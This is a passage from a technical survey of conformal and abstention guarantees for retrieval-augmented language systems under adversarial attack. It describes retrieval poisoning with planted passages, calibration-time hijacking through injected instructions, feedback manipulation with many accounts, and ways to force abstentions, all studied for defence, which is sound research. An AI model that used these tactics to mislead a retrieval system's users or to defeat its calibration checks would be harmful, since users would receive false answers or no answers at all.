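Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose a filter processes 100 answers and leaves 60 empty. Of the other 40, 30 are entirely true and 10 contain a false claim. The measured factuality is (60 + 30)/100, or 90%, which meets a 90% target even though a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim.

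Chen and colleagues propose reporting two more figures: the non-empty rate, which is 40% here, and factuality among the non-empty answers, which is 75%. If F is the usual factuality and N is the non-empty rate, then

factuality among non-empty answers = (F − (1 − N)) / N

In the extreme case, a filter that empties 90 of 100 answers meets a 90% target even if all ten of the others contain false claims. An attacker who causes the filter to delete more text can therefore improve the usual measure, just as extra abstentions improved the unsupported-answer rate in the original version of *In RAG We Trust?*

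A non-empty answer can also be useless. If someone asks when a scientist was born and the filter leaves only "the scientist worked in Paris", the answer is true but doesn't help. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. To separate the filter's effect from the model's own failures, they repeat this measurement on only the questions whose unfiltered answer was good enough.

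All of these measures depend on deciding which claims are true, which GPT-5 nano did by comparing each claim with the reference text. On 200 claims from the biographies, it agreed with one graduate student 76.5% of the time and with another 77.0%, while the two students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was about as consistent as a person, but a target such as 95% is hard to verify when people disagree about a quarter of the labels.

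Chen and colleagues also assumed perfect retrieval. Every question came with a reference text that contained the answer or enough information to work it out, and the attack changed only the claims in the model's output. A scorer could therefore catch a false claim by comparing it with an honest text. If an attacker planted a passage in the retrieved text, a false claim copied from that passage would appear well supported. The experiment may underestimate what an attacker could do through retrieval, although few attackers could make half of an answer's claims false.

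### Planted documents

Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026) report the closest test with planted documents in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*. They study a system for organisations that can't pool their files, such as hospitals. Each of 16 nodes searches its own documents and scores the options of a multiple-choice question. A central hub averages the scores and forms a conformal set.

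In one experiment, Dubey and colleagues added false claims to the documents held by some nodes. An affected node chose the planted wrong answer on 75–94% of questions from OpenBookQA, a school science test. When the documents were honest during calibration and false afterwards, the plain average covered the correct answer only 78–86% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the false claims were present in both phases, the scores stayed exchangeable, and the conformal rules proposed in the paper kept their coverage. This holds only if the attacker writes the claims without knowing the calibration questions and leaves them unchanged.

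An attack can also do harm if it stops before the system goes into use. In another experiment, injected instructions hijacked some of the nodes, which were copies of a small Llama model. Hijacking them only during calibration still pulled the average's coverage below the target. The hijacked nodes lowered the high scores that determine the threshold, which made it too strict for later questions. In an ordinary RAG system, an attacker might get a similar result by publishing unusually clear and correct pages before calibration, then deleting them.

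Averaging over 16 nodes limits the influence of one false source. In most RAG systems, a single model reads all the passages at once, so one persuasive passage could have more influence. A search found no study that calibrated a conformal abstention rule for such a system on clean passages and then measured its error and abstention rates with planted ones.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests a conformal filter on poisoned retrieval. The filter looks for groups of passages that are suspiciously similar. Its guarantee limits how often it intervenes on clean questions, but not how often the model gives wrong answers. The filter raised accuracy on attacked questions only from 15.8% to 20.0%, and an attacker can still mislead the model with passages that don't trigger it.

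## Which conformal methods still give a guarantee against an adversary?

Some conformal methods keep a guarantee under attack, but each requires the developer to know or assume a limit on the attacker in advance. The methods differ mainly in which attacks they cover.

| What the attacker may do | What the developer needs | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Alter each input slightly | A limit on the size of the change | Coverage |
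| Falsify some calibration examples | A limit on their number | Coverage, or that particular prediction sets won't change |
| Control some of the sources | A limit on their number | Coverage |
| Choose every question after seeing past decisions | Accurate feedback on each answer | Approximate control of selective risk over the whole run |

A planted passage in an ordinary RAG system can break any of these conditions.

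### Small changes to the input

If an attacker can change an input only slightly, such as by adding faint noise to a photograph, the developer can calculate the worst score the correct answer could receive and loosen the threshold accordingly. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) does this with a method called CAS. In CAS, the attacker may move each input by up to a fixed distance r, called the radius.

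CAS first smooths the scores. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the scores that a candidate answer receives across the copies. Two similar inputs produce similar collections of noisy copies, so a small change to the input can't change the average much. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a higher score means a worse fit, the simplest limit is

worst score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ)

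where s is the smoothed score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, a score of 0.20 could rise to at most 0.37.

The developer replaces every calibration score with its worst case, then picks the threshold by rank as usual. If the threshold was 0.20, it becomes 0.37, so the prediction sets include more answers. Coverage holds because the correct answer's score under attack can't exceed the worst case calculated from its clean input. The clean inputs are still exchangeable, so with a 90% target this worst case is at or below the new threshold at least 90% of the time.

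This simple limit uses only the average score. An average of 0.20 could come from copies that all score about 0.20, or from a mixture in which a fifth score 1 and the rest score 0, and the formula has to allow for the mixture. CAS uses the whole distribution of scores across the copies, which gives a tighter limit and smaller prediction sets.

The sets still grow quickly with the radius. In one test on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker alter every calibration image, which requires nearly the same adjustment. The sets averaged 3.2 classes at a radius of 0.12 and 7.3 at 0.25. These radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.125 spread evenly over an image changes each value by about half of one brightness level out of 256.

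No comparably small radius covers a rewritten passage. Changing "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" alters two words and reverses the answer, and an attacker who writes the whole passage can change every word. CAS also has a version for binary data that assumes a limit on how many bits an attacker adds or deletes, but Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on a graph of linked documents, not on passages that a language model reads. A radius large enough to allow any rewriting would make the guarantee useless. In the formula above, a radius of 1 raises a threshold of 0.20 to 0.999, which excludes almost nothing.

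The method also takes a lot of computation. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per input, which would mean 10,000 model calls per question in a RAG system. A more natural measure of distance for RAG is the number of passages the attacker replaces. The certificates from isolating passages, discussed later, use this measure.

### False examples in the calibration set

An attacker who can alter calibration examples will usually want to make the correct answers look too easy, because this makes the threshold too strict for later questions. A developer who knows how many examples the attacker could have altered can use that number to correct the threshold.

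Suppose the calibration set has 99 examples and the target is 90%, so the threshold is normally the 90th smallest score. In clean data, at least ten scores are at or above that threshold. An attacker who changes two examples can lower at most two of those scores, so the 92nd smallest score in the altered data is at least as high as the clean threshold. Using the 92nd score as the threshold restores the guarantee. If the attacker may have changed ten examples, no score in the altered data is certain to reach the clean threshold, so the prediction set has to include every answer.

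CAS computes the most cautious threshold consistent with the changes an attacker could have made, which can be less extreme than a threshold based on this count. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of 100 to 150 images, a 90% target, and an attacker who could change a few of the labels.

| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary threshold | Coverage, corrected threshold | Average set size on clean data |
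|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The correction has only a small downside here, but the attacker changed only one or two labels. A developer who builds calibration sets from public web pages or user ratings may have no good reason to assume that so few labels were changed. The correction also covers only attacks on the calibration data, so the developer needs a separate defence against an attacker who later plants passages for new questions.

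*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) limits each example's influence by dividing the calibration data into parts. A number computed from the example itself determines its part, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move the others. Each part produces its own threshold and prediction set. The final set contains the answers that appear in enough of these sets.

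With 22 parts and a 90% target, an answer needs 18 votes to be in the prediction set. One poisoned example can change only the vote of its own part, so an answer with all 22 votes will stay in the set after any four poisoned examples. Five could reduce it to 17 votes, so the method can't then certify that any answer will stay. An answer with no votes will stay out even if the attacker poisons 17 examples. On CIFAR-10, the method certified that more than 93% of prediction sets would keep all their answers after four poisoned examples, and that more than 87% would gain none after 15.

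These certificates apply to individual prediction sets, so an attacker can't concentrate the damage on a few certified questions. But they guarantee only that poisoning won't change a set, which may already have been wrong. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker doesn't alter the new question's passages.

The method's claim of 90% coverage on clean data is less secure. Scholten and Günnemann chose the required number of votes as if the parts voted independently, but all the parts vote on the same question, and a hard question can lose many votes at once. Suppose there are 22 parts, each with nine examples, the fewest a part can have for a 90% target. Each part alone gives 90% coverage, but if the scores have no ties, requiring 18 votes lowers coverage to about 84%. In the experiment, which had about 45 examples per part and a slightly more conservative threshold, measured coverage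 was 90.2%.

Scholten and Günnemann also protect the training data, which was much harder. They train separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and count their votes. With 100 classifiers and four poisoned training images, they could certify for only about 34% of sets that the set would keep all its answers, and the average set grew to 3.2 classes.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this kind of voting to models that write text. If 60 models vote for a word and 39 for its closest rival, the lead of 21 survives ten changes to the training data, because each change can switch at most one vote and so reduce the lead by at most two. The paper certifies that an attacker can't make the model produce anything from a predefined harmful set, such as text that gives a figure of 2.3 g instead of 2.2 g. This suits text better than certifying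 that a word won't change, because many wordings are equally good and each word affects all the later ones. For question answering, a developer would have to list the false answers in advance. The certificate covers only poisoned training data, not passages the model retrieves later.

### A limited number of dishonest sources

The federated system of Dubey and colleagues has 16 nodes and a central hub. It comes closer to RAG because it allows for dishonest nodes that send false information both during calibration and when users ask questions. The developer declares a corruption budget, such as two dishonest nodes, without knowing which nodes they are.

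The method relies on the same nodes being honest throughout. All nodes score the same calibration questions. The hub then considers every group of at least 14 nodes, since any such group could be the honest one. For each group, it calculates a threshold from the group's average calibration scores. It keeps an answer if at least one group's average score for it is within that group's threshold.

Dubey and colleagues give an example with 14 honest nodes and two dishonest ones. On the calibration questions, the honest nodes report a score of 0 and the dishonest ones report 0.8. The new question asks which dry material conducts electricity. The honest nodes give copper 0 and wood 0.1, while the dishonest ones give every option 0.9.

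| Possible honest group | Its threshold | Copper | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 honest nodes | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both dishonest nodes and 12 honest ones | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.214 |

A rule that combined the lowest score from one group with the most lenient threshold from another would keep wood, because 0.10 is less than 0.114. The stricter rule returns only copper, because no single group supports wood. It needs to check 137 groups, which takes little time.

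If at most two nodes are dishonest and the questions are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the correct answer with at least the target probability, whatever the dishonest nodes report. For each question, the method also keeps every answer that a system that saw only the honest nodes' exact scores would have kept. Dishonest nodes can therefore add answers to a set but can't remove a correct answer that the honest nodes support. This prevents an attacker from concentrating errors on chosen questions while overall coverage still meets the target.

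Dubey and colleagues tested the new rule with two dishonest nodes that reported low scores during calibration and high scores afterwards. With Qwen2.5-14B as the scorer and a 90% target, a plain average gave 86% coverage on the school science test OpenBookQA and 70% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The new rule kept coverage at about 90% on both. When the dishonest nodes instead reported the highest possible score in both phases, the new rule's sets contained an average of 1.18 answers on OpenBookQA, compared with 1.12 if the hub had known which nodes were honest. The sets contained a single answer for 83% of OpenBookQA questions but only 20% of MedMCQA questions.

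The rule also kept coverage at 90–91% when documents were true during calibration and false afterwards, the case in which the plain average missed its target. A developer can set the budget cautiously because raising it makes the answer sets only slightly larger. In simulations, raising it from two nodes to six added about 0.2 answers to the average set, compared with about one for a simpler robust rule.

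An attacker could still use dishonest nodes to force abstentions. If the nodes report high scores during calibration, the threshold rises, and low scores afterwards add more answers to the prediction set. Under this attack, the sets contain nearly every answer when the coverage target is well above the model's accuracy. A system that answers only when one candidate remains would almost always abstain.

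The guarantee also requires that an attacker can't create extra nodes and that the calibration answers are correct. If the dishonest nodes change from question to question, the stricter rule's coverage can fall below its target. The simpler rule still works because it allows a different honest group for each question. If each node's probability of failure is known, the developer can calculate the chance that more than two fail and subtract it from the guaranteed coverage.

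Most RAG systems have no fixed set of nodes. They retrieve different passages for every question, and an attacker can register new websites. Treating established publishers as nodes might work if each one held enough documents to answer most questions. The list of candidate answers would also need to be fixed before the nodes score them, although it could include "none of these".

### Learning the threshold from feedback

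A threshold that changes over time can give a guarantee without exchangeability. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes ExAUL, which adjusts the threshold after each question using a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user. An adversary may choose every question and its correct answer after seeing all earlier decisions, but can't see the system's next random choice.

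ExAUL treats each threshold as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The experiments used 1,000 thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. For each question:

1. The system picks a threshold at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. It answers if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
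3. If it answers, the user marks the answer right or wrong.
4. The system turns the outcome into a loss and reduces the weights of thresholds that would have led to high losses.

The loss combines abstention with error above the target. Let a be 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. Let d be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention, where α is the target selective risk. Then

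loss = (a + λd) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the weight on errors. Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, where T is the total number of questions. With 10,000 questions and a 20% target, λ is 100. A right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 0.99 and an abstention costs 0.21.

These costs are close to Chow's rule with c = 0.2. A threshold that minimises them allows an answer only when the chance of error is below about 21%, so with good confidence scores the average error rate will be well below 20%. ExAUL may therefore abstain more than the target requires.

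One user reply can provide information about hundreds of thresholds. Suppose the system's confidence is 0.70, it picks a threshold of 0.50, and the user marks the answer wrong. All 700 thresholds up to 0.70 would have produced the same wrong answer, so the system can assign them the same loss. If it had picked 0.80 and abstained, it would have learned only that the 300 thresholds above 0.70 would also have led it to abstain. ExAUL divides each loss by the probability of picking a threshold on the same side of the confidence score, plus a small constant, so that rarely chosen thresholds are weighted properly.

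On 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, 28.2% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong when it never abstained, compared with a target of 20%. A standard bandit algorithm, which updates only the threshold it picked, lowered this to 24.6%. ExAUL lowered it to 18.1%, close to the 16.6% achieved by a version that received feedback on whether every draft answer was right.

### From regret to selective risk

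Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight. Lee and colleagues prove that ExAUL's regret grows no faster than √(T ln H), where H is the number of thresholds. The standard algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of about √H, which is about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

Their main lemma turns this into a limit on wrong answers. Suppose the system gives N answers, of which W are wrong. The total risk violation is V = W − αN, the number of wrong answers beyond the target. A short proof compares the system with the highest threshold, which always abstains:

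1. Multiply all losses by 1 + λ. The system's total is then (T − N) + λ(W − αN + αT).
2. Always abstaining would give a total of T + λαT.
3. The difference is λV − N. It can't exceed (1 + λ) times the regret, because the best threshold does at least as well as always abstaining.

Rearranging gives

V ≤ (N + (1 + λ) · regret) / λ

With λ = √T, both parts of this limit grow in proportion to √T, so the number of excess errors per question shrinks towards zero as the system handles more questions. The proof doesn't require exchangeability, a calibration set or good confidence scores.

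To test ExAUL against an adversary, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 15,000 questions, with a 20% target for selective risk. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose the questions from two standard datasets after seeing which earlier answers were right and which ExAUL had withheld. The smaller model chose hard questions at first, and ExAUL abstained more often in response. The smaller model then mixed hard questions that GPT-5.4 answered too confidently with easy ones that GPT-5.4 answered too cautiously. Selective risk stayed below 20%.

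This adversary planted no text and didn't know the algorithm or the confidence scores. It was also a language model following a prompt, so a better attacker might have done more damage. In a separate test with simulated users and a 10% target, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention.

### How much protection does the feedback guarantee give?

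The published theoretical bound is loose at the scale of this experiment. With 15,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds, a 20% target and 95% confidence, it allows about 1,600 excess errors if the system answers every question. That number hardly falls when the system answers fewer, so the bound on selective risk gets weaker.

| Answers given, of 15,000 questions | Excess errors allowed | Limit on selective risk |
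|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1,598 | 31% |
| 7,500 | 1,536 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 70% |
| 1,500 | 1,487 | none |

An attacker who makes the system abstain most of the time can therefore remove any useful limit on the answers it still gives.

The guarantee is also an average over the whole run. At the start, ExAUL picks all thresholds with equal probability, so it answers a question with confidence 0.70 about 70% of the time, whatever the target. An attacker who attacks on the first day can therefore mislead many users before the system adapts. An attacker can also wait until the error rate is low, then cause many wrong answers in a row while the average stays within the target. If 10% of the first 9,000 answers are wrong and the next 1,000 are all wrong, selective risk is 19%, which is within a 20% target.

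Errors can also concentrate on one kind of question. Lee and colleagues mixed easy questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions and set a 10% target. About 16–21% of answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5–7% for the easier ones. GPT-5.4's overall selective risk rose from 7% when a fifth of the questions were hard to 14% when four-fifths were. A fraudster who targets one question that users ask 20 times in 15,000 would barely change the average error rate.

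ExAUL controls the error measured from user feedback, so users who believe planted answers directly undermine its guarantee. Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers, and users recognise 1,500 wrong ones but give a thumbs up to 2,000 planted falsehoods. Selective risk is then 15% according to the feedback but 35% in reality. When a user marks a planted falsehood as right, the loss is 0, so ExAUL doesn't penalise the thresholds that let it through. Stricter thresholds that would have blocked it can still lose weight when the system abstains on other questions. Users often can't check an answer, especially when the planted page is the only one on the topic.

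Lee and colleagues tested mistaken feedback by randomly marking 20% of wrong answers as right. With a target risk of 20%, true selective risk rose from 19.9% to 22.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.1% to 19.5% for GPT-5.4. Random mistakes are a mild test because users still reported most wrong answers of every kind. If an attacker plants a convincing page, nearly all the users who see a particular falsehood may approve it. An attacker with many accounts could also mark correct answers wrong, which would push the system towards abstaining.

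Accurate feedback doesn't help much if planted answers have the same confidence scores as correct ones. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible agreement score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the system has to release or withhold all of them. When the target was below 14.8%, ExAUL moved towards abstaining on everything. A planted passage that makes every sample agree on a false answer adds another wrong answer to this top-scoring group.

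## Can abstention be guaranteed when the test inputs are arbitrary?

Abstention can carry a guarantee even when the test inputs are arbitrary, but only in a simpler setting than RAG. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that has labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch of test inputs. An attacker who knows the training data, the correct labels and the learner's algorithm may replace any of the test inputs with anything. The learner can still make few errors on the batch while abstaining on few normal inputs.

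The rule that assigns correct labels must stay the same and belong to a known class, such as all intervals on a line. The learner must also see the whole batch before it decides what to reject. Otherwise, an attacker could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and send thousands of copies. Each copy looks normal by itself, but a dense cluster is suspicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one misclassified image and made 3,000 versions, each with one pixel slightly changed, which together made up half the test batch. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test batch, rejected 24% of the batch, hardly more than the 21% of normal letters it rejected. A simple classifier trained to tell training images from test images could keep errors low while rejecting few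 normal letters, though near-identical copies are an easy attack to spot.

### How Rejectron works

The algorithm behind the guarantee, Rejectron, looks for places where the training data leave the answer open:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples. Because the class contains the true rule, some classifier fits them all.
2. Find a rival classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
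3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to label the remaining inputs.

Ordinary training can find the rival. With n training examples and n test inputs, the developer builds an artificial dataset containing n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the rival, because disagreeing with h on one training example adds n + 1 errors, while agreeing with h on every accepted test input adds at most n.

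Suppose the inputs are numbers, and a number is labelled positive if it lies in some unknown interval. The ten training examples are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and those from 0.65 up are labelled positive. The test batch contains seven ordinary numbers, including 0.2, and three planted copies of 3. None of the ordinary numbers lies between 0.55 and 0.65 or above 0.95. The developer sets ε to 0.15.

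The first classifier might be the interval from 0.6 to 1, which labels 3 as negative. The interval from 0.6 to 4 fits the training examples equally well but labels 3 as positive. The two intervals disagree on 30% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects everything above 1 and up to 4. It accepts 0.2 as negative, because any interval containing both 0.2 and the positive examples would also contain negative examples such as 0.45. No interval that fits the training examples disagrees with the first classifier on the other six numbers either, so the algorithm stops.

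If the batch had contained only one 3, the disagreement would have been 10%, and Rejectron would have accepted that 3. The rejected region also ends at 4, so the developer would have to run the algorithm again if a later batch contained several 5s.

The batch matters even more if all the training examples are negative. The true interval could then lie in any gap between them, but rejecting every gap would mean rejecting almost every new input. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest rejecting only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs, which leaves at most k errors.

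### The guarantee and its rates

The guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner accepts and gets wrong, and the share of normal inputs that it rejects, are both at most

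ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

however the attacker changes the batch. "Normal inputs" here are the ones the batch would have contained without the attack. For intervals with δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and 0.9% with a million of each.

The limit on errors holds because the true rule is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it there while agreeing on every training example, so Rejectron would keep running. The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training example. A region that contains none of 10,000 training examples is unlikely to contain many normal test inputs, provided its shape isn't too complicated.

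A smaller error limit ε allows more rounds and more complicated regions, so the learner may reject more normal inputs. In the interval example with 10,000 inputs, it may reject up to 28.6% of normal inputs when ε is 2%, but only up to 2.9% when ε is 20%.

Learning to handle arbitrary test inputs also takes more data than ordinary learning. Halving the limit takes roughly four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

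As with conformal abstention, the error limit is a share of all inputs, so it doesn't limit selective risk. If the learner accepts 2,000 of 10,000 test inputs, a 7.6% limit allows up to 38% of its answers to be wrong.

### Can a computer run it efficiently?

Rejectron relies on finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can be intractable even for simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that accepting or rejecting an entire batch is no easier than deciding on each input separately, if the learner must work for every possible distribution.

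They show how to turn any efficient whole-batch learner into one that rejects individual inputs. When the whole-batch learner rejects, it means the test batch differs in some way from the training data. This gives a test that can tell a single test input from a training input slightly better than chance. The method combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and abstains in regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

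Both tasks are therefore hard even for linear rules. An efficient method for either would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty for linear rules by letting the learner, before it sees the test batch, ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

### Deciding one input at a time

Most systems have to respond before they see the next question. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies the setting mentioned earlier, in which an attacker can insert inputs into a stream. The learner sees the correct label after each input but never finds out which ones the attacker inserted. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty.

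If a learner cannot abstain, an attacker can force endless mistakes even when the learner only has to find the cut-off between numbers labelled negative and positive. The attacker does this by always choosing a number in the range where the cut-off might still lie. By letting the learner abstain, Goel and colleagues limited the total of mistakes and needless abstentions to the order of d² log T over T rounds, provided the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs. Heinzler later corrected inaccuracies in their arguments and extended the approach to noisy labels for cut-offs.

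Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to the order of d log T. Their learner tracks how much uncertainty remains about the true rule. For each input, it calculates how much would remain if the label were positive and if it were negative. If both figures are more than three-quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of it. The method guarantees that

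mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

average needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β

where the developer chooses β. For a single cut-off (d = 1), 10,000 rounds and β = 10,000, this means at most 32 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

Suppose the cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner answers every question while the range of possible cut-offs is wider than 1/10,000. Each mistake at least halves this range. After at most 15 mistakes, the range is narrow enough that the learner abstains on every input inside it, and normal inputs almost never fall there.

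The task is harder if the learner doesn't know what normal inputs look like. Goel and colleagues solved this only for a few simple classes. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covers every class with a finite VC dimension, with errors growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then lowered this to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. In the cut-off example, their limit on mistakes rises from 32 to about 650 when the learner balances mistakes against needless abstentions.

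These general results assume that the attacker chose the inserted inputs in advance. For attackers who react to the learner's decisions, Blanchard and colleagues give guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules. ExAUL, the feedback method discussed earlier, doesn't need a known class, but it penalises every abstention.

### When rejecting an altered input has a cost

Not penalizing abstention on altered inputs can make an oversensitive system look good. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, a method for training image classifiers to reject attacks. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images. For 75.5% of images, it classified the original correctly and either rejected or correctly classified every altered version that the researchers' attacks produced. But the researchers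 could force it to abstain on 99.3% of images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose a loss that counts rejections of slightly altered images as failures but penalizes rejection less when the changes are larger. Their method, CPR, searches for a small change to the input that would alter the classifier's prediction and rejects the input if it finds one. The table shows the share of images on which an attack caused a failure.

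| Images and largest change per pixel | Method | Rejecting any altered image is free | Rejecting a very slight change counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.4 | CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| Digits, 0.4 | CPR | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 72.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% |

CPR avoided most of the extra failures, but it still failed on more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A RAG developer could use a similar loss that counts an abstention as a failure when the attacker has replaced only one passage and the others still support the answer.

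Abstaining more often also makes a system less useful on normal inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that widening the region where a fixed classifier abstains reduces errors on attacked inputs and increases errors on normal ones. They count an abstention as an error on a normal input but not on an attacked one, so the result follows almost directly from the definitions. If the added region contains 4% of normal inputs, all previously classified correctly, and 10% of attacked inputs, all previously misclassified, the error rate rises by 4 percentage points on normal inputs and falls by 10 on attacked ones. The proof doesn't rule out a different classifier that reduces both error rates.

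### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Noticing that someone has altered an input sounds easier than classifying it correctly anyway. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two are closely related. Suppose a detector classifies a normal input correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε of it. It's then possible to build a classifier that never abstains and is correct on every version within ε/2:

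1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

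The search would usually take far too long to be a practical defence, but it is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 on CIFAR-10, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

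Researchers had proved that, for some tasks, any classifier that is highly accurate on normal inputs must be vulnerable to small changes to them. Tramèr's argument implies that any equally accurate detector for these tasks must be vulnerable to changes twice as large.

The proof works for any distance metric, including the number of passages that differ between two contexts of five. Suppose a RAG system answers correctly from honest passages, and either answers correctly or abstains when an attacker replaces up to two of them. In principle, a second system could then answer correctly when the attacker replaces one. It would replace one passage at a time with every possible alternative until the first system answers, and return that answer. Anyone who claims that a defence detects any two planted passages without losing honest answers is therefore also claiming that four honest passages are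 enough to recover the truth.

Tramèr's result is compatible with Rejectron's guarantee because it applies to a detector that the developer fixes before the attack, whereas Rejectron sets its rejection rule after receiving the attacker's inputs.

### What carries over to RAG?

In RAG, the input is a question with its passages. Rejectron's guarantee holds only if a fixed rule gives the correct answer for every such input. Planted passages can make this impossible, because the same question and passages can have different true answers, as in the earlier comparison of two worlds. A developer could keep the rule fixed by defining the correct answer as whatever the passages support, but a model that repeated a planted claim about Anne Archer would count as correct.

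Even a small departure from a fixed rule weakens the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

Rejectron would also reject nearly everything it hadn't seen in training if the class of rules were as flexible as a large language model. For almost any new input, some setting of the model's parameters would fit all the training examples and still give a different answer. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, a 5% limit would require about 37 trillion training examples and as many test inputs.

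A developer could apply Rejectron to a much smaller classifier, such as a linear rule that uses ten measurements of the question and passages to predict whether the draft answer is right. Here d is 11, and a 5% limit requires about 160,000 labelled examples and as many test questions. But those measurements would have to determine whether an answer is right, and an attacker could write passages that produce the same measurements as honest ones. Rejectron's basic idea has had some practical influence, and *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) names the algorithm as the main motivation for its test for harmful changes in data.

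Waiting for a batch is also awkward for a chatbot, whose users expect an immediate answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system could classify inputs immediately and run the check daily to flag suspicious ones. For a chatbot, this could help find planted pages, but only after users had read the false answers. As with ExAUL, an attacker could also target one rare question without exceeding the limit on average error.

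Above all, these guarantees do little to prevent forced abstentions. Rejectron's total rejection rate can be as high as its rate on normal inputs plus the share of inputs that the attacker altered. If an attacker alters 30% of the batch, the learner can reject all of that 30% without violating the guarantee. The sequential methods also do not penalize abstentions on inserted inputs. This suits Blanchard and colleagues' example, a system that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If the system declines to guess on an attacker's input, the program runs at its usual speed. In RAG, however, the altered input usually contains an honest person's question, and abstaining leaves that person without an answer.

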